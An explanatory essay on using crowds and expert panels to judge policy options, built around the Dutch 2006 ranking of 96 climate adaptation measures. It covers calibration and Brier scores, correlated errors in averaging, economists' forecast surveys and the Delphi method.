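# Crowdsourced judgement in policy analysis

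## What does policy analysis need to know, and why is it hard to find out?

Policy analysis compares the actions a government could take on a problem by what each would achieve, what it would cost, and who would gain or lose. An action of this kind, such as a tax, a subsidy or a flood barrier, is called a policy measure. Firm evidence about measures is usually scarce, so analysts rely on judgement, most often that of a few specialists. In crowdsourced judgement, an analyst puts the same question to many people, called a crowd, collects their answers separately and combines them into one. It is an expert crowd if the analyst chose its members for their knowledge of the subject, and a lay crowd if not.

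Crowds can do four jobs for a policy analyst. They can code data, which means sorting documents or images into categories. They can also rate policy measures, predict which measure will work, and forecast the outside events a policy depends on. Good results in one job are weak evidence about another, because the jobs differ in difficulty. Someone coding a document can find the answer in the text, but someone forecasting an election can't look up the result.

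### Ninety-six ways to adapt a country

In 2006 the Dutch government was preparing a national strategy for adapting to the effects of climate change, as distinct from cutting emissions. A team from Dutch universities and research institutes searched the literature, held workshops with interested parties, and identified 96 options. *Adapting to climate change in The Netherlands* (de Bruin, Dellink and colleagues, 2009) lists these options, which range from new planting dates on farms, through sewers and evacuation plans, to abandoning the whole of the low-lying Netherlands.

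Such choices have since become more pressing. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change. Even if international public finance tripled, it would cover at most 29 per cent of that, according to Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026). Governments that can pay for only part of what they need have to find some way to rank their options.

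To rank the Dutch list properly, an analyst would want four kinds of input.

| What the analyst needs | Example from the Dutch case | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the present | Where the weak spots in the dikes are | Inspection and records |
| Predictions of what each measure would do | How much flood damage wider river beds would prevent by 2050 | Later outcomes, set against an estimate of what would have happened anyway |
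| Forecasts of outside conditions | Whether the sea rises by 20, 60 or 110 cm by 2100 | Time |
| Judgements of value | How much benefits to nature should count against benefits to farming | No measurement; somebody has to decide |

The Dutch team dealt with outside conditions by treating the national weather institute's central estimate of climate change as certain. The institute had also published low and high estimates, and the table gives the sea level for all three. Using one estimate made the job manageable, but it meant that the ranking applied to only one future. De Bruin and colleagues acknowledged that later work should look for measures that work well in several.

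For everything else they relied on experts, who scored each option from 1 (very low priority) to 5 (very high priority) on five criteria:

- importance: the gross benefits, chiefly the damage avoided;
- urgency: the need to act now because delay would be costly or irreversible;
- no-regret: whether the option is worth having even if the climate does not change;
- co-benefits: gains for other sectors and policy goals;
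- mitigation: whether the option also reduces greenhouse gas emissions.

A weighted sum turned the five scores into one:

priority = 0.40 × importance + 0.20 × urgency + 0.15 × no-regret + 0.15 × co-benefits + 0.10 × mitigation

Managing nature and water together scored 5 on the first four criteria and 4 on mitigation. This gave it a total of 4.9, tied with five other options for the highest on the list. Abandoning the low-lying Netherlands scored 1.3.

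### Judgements of fact and judgements of value

A factual judgement is a claim about how the world is or will be. Evidence could show it to be right or wrong, even if nobody has that evidence yet. A value judgement is about what is worth having, and how much of one good thing to give up for another. In the Dutch formula, the scores are mostly factual judgements and the weights are value judgements, and changing the weights can greatly change an option's ranking.

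The experts rated water storage on farmland, for example, very high on no-regret, high on urgency and co-benefits, and medium on importance and mitigation. If those ratings are read as 5, 4 and 3, the formula gives the option a score of 3.65, which puts it well down the list. Swapping two weights, so that no-regret counts for 40 per cent and importance for 15, raises the score to 4.15 without any new information about the option. Such changes have little effect on the options at the very top, because they score high on everything. They matter more further down the list, where options are good at some things and poor at others.

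Discounting works the same way. Economists reduce future costs and benefits to a present value, using a rate that depends partly on how much weight the future deserves. The Dutch team used the official rate of 4 per cent, which the government later lowered to 2.5 per cent. At the lower rate, avoiding €100 million of damage forty years from now is worth about €37 million today, rather than about €21 million.

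In the Dutch exercise, experts supplied the weights at a workshop on 1 September 2006, with some disagreement among individuals. De Bruin and colleagues offered the result as a starting point for discussion and did not present it as objective. They were right to be cautious, because a hydrologist knows better than a shopkeeper how much water a field will hold, but has no better claim to say how much the farmer's loss should count. Bonnie Wintle and four co-authors argue similarly in their chapter on judgement in Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), a handbook on evidence and decisions. They say that every decision mixes judgements of fact and value, and that experts are useful for the factual kind. One of their examples is the cane toad, an invasive species that was released because of political and public pressure, despite an expert's warning in 1936. The 
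case is nevertheless often cited as a failure of expertise.

A survey of a representative sample can show what a population wants, which a panel of engineers cannot. But it does not resolve disagreements about values. If half the respondents want to keep a polder for farming and half want to flood it for birds, the average answer describes a position that nobody holds. Also, people who happen to be working on a website one afternoon do not represent the electorate.

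### Hundreds of options and a handful of experts

Ninety-six options is not an unusual number. *Experiments on Crowdsourcing Policy Assessment* (Prpić, Taeihagh and Melton, 2017) notes that the alternatives in a policy problem "can number in the hundreds" and cites evidence that policymakers seldom consider more than a few. Part of the reason is the time it takes to assess them. Scoring 96 measures on five criteria requires 480 judgements from each expert, which is a full working day at one a minute with no breaks. The Dutch team had a separate group score the options for technical, social and institutional complexity, which adds another 288 judgements. Measures also interact. Raising a water table may help nature and hurt farming, and two flood schemes may duplicate each other. Ninety-six measures form 4,560 pairs, and checking each pair for one minute would take one person nearly two working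 weeks.

Few people can do this work well, and they have other jobs. The Dutch study ran from May to September 2006, according to the catalogue record of the full report by van Ierland, de Bruin and colleagues (2007), *Routeplanner naar een klimaatbestendig Nederland*. It produced only a preliminary ranking, using a method that de Bruin and colleagues recommend for its relatively low research cost. The expert group was also small. Prpić and colleagues later put the same 96 options to two lay crowds, for about $250 and in about three weeks, and estimated that each crowd had more than ten times as many members as the expert group.

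Extra people are best placed to remove these obstacles. An analyst can split the list into 96 separate jobs and have hundreds of people work on them at once, which addresses cost, speed and coverage together. Averaging more people's ratings also reduces random error, which comes from slips and moods that push one rater's score up and another's down. One rater who misreads a question can noticeably shift the average of five ratings but hardly changes the average of fifty.

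But splitting the list among raters makes the measures harder to compare. The Dutch team picked experts with a broad view across sectors because ranking meant comparing a sewer with a forest. Someone who rates a single measure for a few cents doesn't make that comparison. The analyst has to make it afterwards from the scores, even though different raters may have meant different things by a 4.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

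The natural way to check a policy measure is to see what happened where a government tried it. For the Dutch options, there was little such evidence. De Bruin and colleagues could put some figure on the costs of 17 of the 96 options and the benefits of five, and four of the benefit figures were only lower bounds. It was also hard to tell how much of the cost was due to climate change, because dikes need maintenance anyway and the soil is sinking in parts of the country.

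Analysts can also learn little from the international record about whether climate adaptation policies worked. Countries have reported more than 1,600 adaptation actions under the Paris Agreement, but few report what those actions achieved, according to *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies*, UNEP-CCC's summary of UNEP's 2025 review. In *Global progress on adaptation implementation*, a chapter of that review, Leiter, Njuguna and colleagues (2025) found that most countries do not consistently connect information on hazards and risks with information on actions and results.

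Some of this is due to neglect, which better monitoring would fix, and some is due to timing. The Dutch ranking extended to 2050, and a sea wall built to withstand a rare storm may stand for decades before one arrives. Yet governments often have to decide first on the measures with the longest lead times.

Even with perfect records, the effect of a measure would be hard to establish, because it is the difference between what happened with the measure and what would have happened without it, and only one of the two happens. If a town builds a flood barrier and stays dry, the barrier may have worked or the river may never have risen. The chapter in Sutherland's handbook describes a common mistake in judging such effects. Extreme years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anybody does, so a measure introduced just after a disaster will look effective even if it is useless.

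Where they can, researchers address the problem with a randomised experiment. They choose at random which people or places receive a measure, then compare the outcomes of those that receive it with those that don't. The difference is an estimate of the treatment effect. This is feasible for a subsidy that goes to some farmers and not others, but not for a barrier that protects a whole coast. When a government rejects a measure, there are no outcomes to observe, so analysts never find out whether it would have done better than the option chosen.

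More people can help when the evidence exists but is scattered. Many readers can get through sixteen hundred project reports in many formats sooner than a few can. If no one measured an outcome, however, a crowd can only estimate it, and its members may all rely on the same assumption. Suppose every rater accepts the central figure of 60 cm for sea-level rise and the sea then rises by 110 cm. Every rating of every dike will be wrong in the same direction. Averaging the ratings does not reduce this shared error, which is the part of the error that members of a crowd have in common.

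### How good is expert judgement?

Where data are missing, policy analysis depends heavily on how accurate the judges are. An expert who gives an event a 70 per cent chance is not proved wrong if the event doesn't happen, so researchers measure accuracy across many judgements, in two ways.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If someone is well calibrated, then of all the things they call 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

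Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten rivers will flood this winter, and six of the ten do.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% for every river | No: 60% flooded | 0.33 |
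| Ben | 60% for every river | Yes | 0.24 |
| Carla | 80% for five rivers, of which four flooded; 40% for the other five, of which two flooded | Yes | 0.20 |

Anna's score comes from six small penalties of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and four large ones of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. These total 3.30, which divided by ten gives 0.33. She would have scored better by saying 50 per cent each time. Ben is perfectly calibrated but has told the authorities nothing about which rivers to watch. Carla has a better Brier score because her forecasts do distinguish between rivers.

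Anna is, unfortunately, fairly typical of officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller set asked for forecasts. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

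The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less confident in every answer. Warning them helped a little. Those who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

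These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman acknowledges this and cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit that erred in the opposite direction, towards too much caution. The figures are best read as evidence about experts' first impressions, but a panel member making a four-hundredth rating in one day may also have little more than a first impression to give.

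Longer-term evidence on political and economic forecasts is not much more encouraging. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, gathered more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who made their living from such judgements. The chapter in Sutherland's handbook reports that they performed barely better than chance. It also reports that weather forecasters have been strikingly accurate, and that in a sample of 19,396 observations the odds implied by racegoers' bets matched the horses' actual rate of winning almost perfectly. Wintle and her co-authors attribute the difference to the task. Weather forecasters and bettors deal with a fairly regular world and find out within hours or days whether they were right. Policy analysts mostly lack both advantages. For example, a specialist who rated a dike scheme in 2006 may not learn until 2050 whether the rating was sound.

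The usual signs of expertise are a poor guide to which experts will be accurate. The chapter describes work by Mark Burgman and colleagues, who had groups of specialists, from epidemiologists to frog biologists, rate one another's ability and then answer factual questions in their own fields. Those with the highest standing were no more accurate than the rest. Years of experience and professional speciality have been no better at predicting accuracy under uncertainty. This is a practical argument for asking several people, because relying on one is unwise if nobody can tell in advance who is right.

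It is less clear that asking more people corrects overconfidence. Averaging helps when people are too sure of opposite things, because their errors offset each other, but not when they are all too sure of the same thing. In Friedman's survey, half the respondents judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Barring an exact tie, one statement had to be true, so the two average answers should have added up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of them. People tend to believe whatever statement they are shown, and averaging many officials' answers did not remove this bias. Rewording the question would have done more than adding respondents. Surveying different people would not have made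 much difference either, since 775 members of the public who took one version of the survey were about as overconfident as the officials.

### Interests and loyalties

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. De Bruin and colleagues excluded specialised stakeholders from the cross-sector scoring because they expected them to concentrate on their own sector. The separation could not be complete in a small country. The organisations represented in the project included four ministry directorates and an insurance company, and the options included private insurance against flood and drought damage. That option received a middling 3.0, so there is no sign that anyone inflated its score, but readers of any expert ranking still have to consider that possibility.

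Loyalty to a discipline is harder to spot than a financial stake. Wintle and her co-authors give the example of a geneticist and a demographer who are both honest but use different evidence to explain the same species' decline.

A larger, more varied group can offset this kind of bias if its members lean in different directions. If a whole profession has the same stake, recruiting more of its members only makes the bias look like consensus. An open invitation also risks adding bias, because the people with the most to gain are the most likely to take part.

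### What does "likely" mean?

Even an accurate and disinterested expert can be misunderstood. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds the drafters had in mind. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed when they settled on the phrase.

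Kent wanted a fixed table that tied each word to a range of numbers. Several bodies have since adopted one, but their tables differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60 to 90 per cent for NATO. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews research which found that the numbers people gave for the IPCC's terms agreed poorly with the official ones, and that showing them the table improved agreement only slightly. Even so, most people prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

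Professionals who use words for probability every day also disagree about what they mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked Scottish avalanche forecasters and people who use their forecasts to put numbers on the terms in the bulletins. The numbers varied widely within both groups, and both tended to overestimate the chance of setting off an avalanche. Their answers also depended on whether the question asked for a percentage or a frequency.

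A bigger crowd does not make vague forecasts more precise, and may make the vagueness harder to notice. If eighty people out of a hundred call a measure "likely to succeed", the analyst knows how many chose that phrase but still has no probability of success. Asking for numerical probabilities solves this, and works as well with five people as with five hundred. It also allows forecasts to be scored, since a Brier score can't be calculated from "a serious possibility". Structured methods for questioning experts combine numerical estimates with other safeguards.

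### Three forms of crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing means using information technology to draw on the knowledge or labour of many scattered people to solve a problem, complete a task or generate ideas. In *Crowdsourcing*, a review of its place in policy-making, Taeihagh (2017) distinguishes three main forms. In paid microtasks, people do online jobs that take seconds or minutes, for small sums. In prize contests, an organisation posts a problem and rewards the best solution. In open collaboration, volunteers contribute to a shared site or a public discussion. Prpić, Taeihagh and Melton (2017), in *A Framework for Policy Crowdsourcing*, compared the three on practical grounds. The crowd sizes they give date from the mid-2010s.

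| | Paid microtasks | Prize contests | Open collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Crowdflower | Kaggle, InnoCentive | Wikipedia, Reddit, social media |
| Cash cost | A payment for each completed task | Prizes fixed in advance, from a few hundred dollars to a million or more | Little or none |
| Crowd within reach | Millions | Hundreds of thousands | From a handful to hundreds of millions |
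| Time to first results | Minutes | Weeks to months | Immediate with an existing following, very long without one |
| Anonymity | High | Medium | Varies |
| Size of task | Very small | A complete solution | Anything from a comment to an encyclopedia |
| Reliability | Medium | High | Varies; contributions may never come |

Each form would suit a different part of the Dutch problem. An analyst could pay microtask workers to rate measures one at a time, or to code reports from other countries. A contest could produce a better model of flood damage. Open collaboration could identify a 97th option, or a local objection that no expert had considered. Microtask workers work separately, but contributors to an online discussion read and react to one another's views, so their judgements are not independent.

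When Taeihagh reviewed the field, policy use of crowdsourcing had centred on open collaboration, which researchers had applied mainly to setting the agenda, defining problems and evaluating existing policies. With few exceptions they had neglected contests and microtasks, and work on policy design was extremely rare. In his best-known example of success, Finland's Ministry of the Environment invited the public to describe problems with off-road traffic such as snowmobiles and to suggest solutions, which a group of citizens and experts then evaluated. The best-known embarrassment happened in Britain, where a research council asked the public to name a ship, got "Boaty McBoatface", and named it after Sir David Attenborough instead. Both organisers asked the public for ideas and preferences, not for estimates that could turn out to be true or false.

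Taeihagh saw a much larger role for crowdsourcing, arguing that it has the potential to ease problems of "data and judgment acquisition" in policy design. Both expert and lay crowds could collect and describe possible measures, examine how they interact, and assess proposals. The claim is reasonable for speed, cost and coverage, and the microtask figures support it. But it is still only a claim about potential, and he supports it by citing his own earlier work, some of it written with Prpić and Melton. Collecting many judgements quickly also doesn't ensure that they are good. He lists several ways in which a crowd can go wrong: falling quality as the numbers grow, fraud, and organised groups that take over an open call for their own ends.

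## Why can many judgements be more accurate than one?

Averaging reduces error because some people guess too high and others too low. Simple algebra shows that the error of the average guess can't be larger than the average error of the individual guesses. The improvement depends on the size of the crowd and on how similar its members' errors are.

### What averaging guarantees

Suppose a flood scheme will protect 30 farms, and four people guess 22, 28, 30 and 48. The mean of their guesses is 32, which is 2 more than the true number.

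| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −8 | 64 | −10 | 100 |
| 28 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 48 | 18 | 324 | 16 | 256 |
| Average | 2 | 98 | 0 | 94 |

The crowd's squared error is 2² = 4, which is also 98 − 94. The match is no accident, because for any set of guesses:

(mean − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean)²

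The last term is the variance of the judgements, which measures how much people disagree. So the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus this variance.

To prove this, we can write each person's error as (guess − mean) + (mean − truth). Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The second part is the same for everyone, and the first part averages zero across the crowd because distances above and below a mean cancel, so the products also average zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

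Social scientists call this the diversity prediction theorem. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on combining the predictions of several models. They stress that it holds only for squared error and the ordinary mean, so it covers the Brier score, which is a squared error. If one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance, another gives it 90 per cent, and it happens, their average Brier score is 0.085, but their mean forecast of 75 per cent scores 0.0625. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to value judgements such as the weights in the Dutch formula.

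A variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never higher than the members' average squared error, and it is lower if the members disagree at all. The mean may still be less accurate than the best member, who in this case guessed exactly 30, or than an engineer outside the crowd who has inspected the site.

Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the identity does not mean that more disagreement will reduce the crowd's error, because changing the guesses changes the average individual error as well as the variance. If the person who guessed 48 had guessed 68, the variance would have risen from 94 to 329, but the average squared error would have risen from 98 to 378, so the crowd's squared error would have risen from 4 to 49. Scott Page, who popularised the theorem, has warned against picking the most diverse group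 available, although Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page blamed large crowd errors on a lack of diversity.

### Errors that people share

The identity describes one question after the answer is known. An analyst who is planning a survey needs to know what to expect over many questions. Assume for now that nobody leans consistently high or low, that each judge's error has the same variance, s², and that any two judges' errors have the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors are identical. The variance of the mean's error for n judges is then:

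s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from adding up the errors and dividing by n. The variance of the sum has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each judge paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]. As the crowd grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change.

One form of shared error is correlation, where the same surprise throws off everyone's answer to a particular question. Another is shared bias, where the crowd's answers lean the same way on question after question. If everyone guesses 6 too high on average, the mean is also 6 too high on average, which adds 6² = 36 to its mean squared error whatever the size of the crowd. The table uses s² = 100.

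| Judges | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) | Correlated errors and a shared bias of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 136 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.5 | 69.5 |
| Very many | 0 | 30 | 66 |

A crowd of positively correlated judges is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for that number, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, twenty judges are equivalent to about three independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

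Real experts often agree more closely than that. Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Correlations between judgements can overstate the problem, since good judges also agree when they are all correct. But people usually agree because they use the same data and have similar training and methods, which can also lead them to make the same errors.

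### More people or different people?

Going from n judges to n + 1 lowers the variance by s²(1 − r)/[n(n + 1)]. In the example with r = 0.3, the second judge lowers it by 35, the sixth by 2.3, and the twenty-first by less than 0.2. Recruiting more people of the same kind is therefore worthwhile when the crowd is small, or when most of its error comes from slips and guesses that differ from person to person. Going from 10 people to 100 cuts the variance by 59 per cent if the correlation is 0.05, but by only 2 per cent if it is 0.8.

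Once shared error dominates, adding people who make different mistakes helps more than adding people who make the same ones. Suppose two professions are equally accurate, with an individual error variance of 100, and that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each profession but only 0.1 between them. Averaging three people from each would give an error variance of 31.7, slightly better than twenty people from one profession. Ten from each would give 23.5, lower than any number of people from one profession could give. If the second profession were less accurate, with an individual error variance of 150, ten from each would still give 29.2, which is also lower than the first profession could reach alone.

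In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) modelled which mix of forecaster types makes a group most accurate. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate, because individual errors mostly average out while shared errors remain.

A useful additional judge knows something about the question and has different information or methods. A low correlation with the other judges is not enough by itself. In Broomell and Budescu's model, unreliable judges also agree less with their colleagues, because their answers contain more noise.

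The same reasoning applies to bias. If half the crowd leans 6 too high and the other half 2 too low, the mean is 2 too high, and the penalty falls from 36 to 4. But an analyst can rarely measure people's biases without past questions whose answers are known, and many policy measures have no such questions. Including people from outside the profession does not guarantee that biases will balance, since lay people can share a mistaken belief too, as they did when forecasting the results of a German education experiment, which a later section describes. Where everyone relies on the same assumption, such as the Dutch sea-level estimate, varying the assumption may be more useful than varying the profession.

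### How many economists are enough?

Economic forecasting has the data to check how quickly the gains from adding forecasters run out. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968, and about 40 people have taken part each time since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used its forecasts of economic growth and inflation, one to four quarters ahead, up to mid-2023. For every crowd size from 1 to 20, they drew that many forecasters at random in each quarter, averaged their forecasts and calculated the mean squared error over the whole period. They did this 30,000 times for each size and plotted the average error against the number of forecasters.

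The curves fall steeply and then flatten, almost exactly as the correlation formula predicts. The table gives the fitted formula's values as a percentage of a single forecaster's mean squared error.

| Forecast | 1 forecaster | 5 forecasters | 15 forecasters | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 100 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 100 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 83.1 |
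| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 100 | 66.4 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 100 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 63.0 |

Most of the possible gain in accuracy comes from the first five to ten forecasters. The eleventh adds only 1.8 per cent as much as the second. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the typical (root-mean-square) error in annualised growth falls from about 4.3 percentage points with one economist to 3.9 with an unlimited number, and the error in inflation falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

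The gains are larger for inflation than for growth because economists' errors are less alike. The estimated correlations between their errors are 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for growth. Diebold and colleagues link this to the models that economists use. Simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, so forecasters have little reason to use others. Inflation is more complicated, and the choice of model is less settled.

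The formula fits closely even though real forecasters differ in accuracy and in how correlated their errors are. Diebold and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible groups of a given size, the formula holds exactly when s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by that variance. They assume that errors average zero over time, so any lasting bias in the real forecasts would show up in their results as correlation.

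The figure of five to ten comes from professionals who follow the same economy and publish in the same field, so it doesn't apply to every crowd. A crowd of careless raters with weakly correlated errors would need to be larger. The figure is also an average over random groups. Some groups of five do much worse than others, and a larger panel gives some protection against drawing a bad one. Diebold and colleagues therefore say their result doesn't necessarily mean that existing surveys are too big, though they conclude that fewer respondents may be adequate.

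### Does the crowd beat its members?

Many popular accounts of crowds begin with Francis Galton, who in 1907 analysed a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth and found that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the truth. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, suspected that people remember such successes and forget the failures. They tested the idea on 8,650 sets of forecasts from an American survey, covering ten economic indicators. The mean forecast was closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts in 66.8 per cent of cases, but closer than all of them in only 1.7 per cent.

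These figures measure the crowd's rank among its members, whereas the identity concerns the size of its error. A crowd can rank low even when its squared error is well below its members' average. If the truth is 30 and four people guess 29, 30, 31 and 70, the mean is 40, and three of the four beat it. Yet the crowd's squared error is 100, about a quarter of the members' average of 400.5. In one real case, 85 per cent of 39 economists beat the crowd because four others were wildly wrong. Reia and Fontanari point out that this is consistent with the identity. They conclude that the identity is largely irrelevant to whether one should use a crowd. That goes too far, because someone who has to pick one forecaster without knowing who is reliable might pick one of those four.

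Beating every member is also a demanding test. With about 37 economists in a typical round, one will often land close to the truth, perhaps by luck, and nobody can identify that person in advance. The crowd's failure to beat most of its members in a third of cases is more informative. Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses were equally spread out, but independent and centred on the truth. The simulated crowds beat most of their members 99.8 per cent of the time, and all of them 16.3 per cent of the time. In 85 per cent of the real cases, the crowd's error was too large to be plausibly explained by independent, unbiased guessing. The economists therefore shared much of their error, though the test can't distinguish a lasting bias from a surprise that caught everyone out that quarter.

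A follow-up, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022), compared the size of the errors in 15,455 sets of forecasts for twenty indicators. The crowd's forecast was off by about 20 per cent on average, compared with 22 per cent for an economist picked at random and 15 per cent for the economist who turned out to be closest. A standard statistical model that extrapolates from past values was off by 31 per cent. Most of the crowd's advantage over the model therefore came from asking economists at all, and averaging their forecasts added a little. That modest gain is in line with the growth forecasts that Diebold and colleagues studied, where a 20 per cent fall in squared error means the typical error fell by about 10 per cent.

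The median ranked higher than the mean when compared with individual members' estimates. No more than half the members can be more accurate than the median, because everyone whose estimate is on the other side of the median from the truth is at least as wrong. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found almost no difference in accuracy between the median and the mean.

Lay crowds have the same mix of successes and failures. Reia and Fontanari also studied four guessing tasks given to groups of about 100 to 140 students.

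| Task | True value | Mean guess | Error | Students the crowd beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 2% | 85% |
| Weight of a bag of beans | 1.75 kg | 1.91 kg | 9% | 84% |
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16% | 70% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 560 | 29% | 62% |

The students' estimates were best for the strip, which is about as long as a hand span, a length they probably knew. For the book, the average estimate from 140 students was 224 pages too low, and adding another thousand students with the same misconception would not have brought it much closer to the true number.

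Averaging can also fail when a few people are wrong by enormous factors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 expert panels with 698 members and 586 questions whose answers are known. Measured by percentage error, the average of the experts' best estimates was only slightly better than the estimate of an expert picked at random, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. For one very small quantity, the average was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. The formula for the variance of the mean assumes that such extremes are rare enough for the variance to stabilise as judgements are added, but the variance of these errors showed no sign of stabilising.

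Cooke advises analysts to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". His data support that advice when experts' best estimates are simply averaged, though he measures error in percentages, which gives enormous weight to misses on tiny quantities. The data are weaker evidence against consulting many experts, because he reports that combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty worked far better than averaging their best estimates.

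## How should many judgements be collected and combined?

After choosing a crowd, an analyst must decide how to question its members (elicitation) and how to combine their answers (aggregation). The two choices are linked because an aggregation rule that suits people who worked alone can work poorly for people who discussed their answers.

### Asking experts in rounds

Experts who meet in one room can share what they know, but their rank, confidence and speaking order can influence the group's answer. RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method as an alternative in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

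| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each expert answers the same questions alone | The first or most senior speaker influences the rest |
| A facilitator sends everyone the panel's answers and reasons, without names | Experts have different information, and may defer to status |
| Each expert answers again, alone | People dislike changing their minds in public |
| The facilitator stops when the answers have settled | Experts drop out as the rounds go on |

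Two or three Delphi rounds are usually enough, according to *The Delphi method* in OTexts' online forecasting textbook. The final forecast usually gives every expert equal weight, so one extreme answer can still distort it.

The Delphi method rests on the premise that repeated questions and feedback help a panel to develop a consensus, which then serves as evidence (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). But experts can converge without becoming more accurate as a group. In the earlier example, the guesses for the number of farms a flood scheme will protect were 22, 28, 30 and 48, and the true number is 30. If everyone sees the mean of 32 and moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 27, 30, 31 and 40. The variance falls from 94 to 23.5, but the mean is still 32. A second round improves the panel's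 estimate only if people move towards the truth on balance, for example because someone supplies a fact that the others lacked.

Written comments may not bring out such facts, so some panels add a conversation. Dmitry Khodyakov of RAND describes the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (i2Insights, 2023). Panellists rate the items twice, and between the two rounds they hold a moderated discussion, usually in person, that concentrates on the points where they disagree. They lose their anonymity, and a panel can have no more than 18 members if everyone is to participate meaningfully.

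Khodyakov and his colleagues developed ExpertLens in the late 2000s to run such panels online. Participants rate the items, compare their ratings with the group's, discuss them anonymously on a message board, and then rate again. RAND's *What Is ExpertLens?* lists the advantages as larger panels, no travel costs, participation at any hour and less "groupthink". These are the developer's own claims, and most concern cost and convenience rather than accuracy.

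Each additional round of scoring adds to the experts' work. A full second round on the 96 Dutch climate measures would have required another 480 scores from each expert. A less laborious option, suggested by the RAND/UCLA approach, is to discuss and rescore only the measures on which the first scores were furthest apart.

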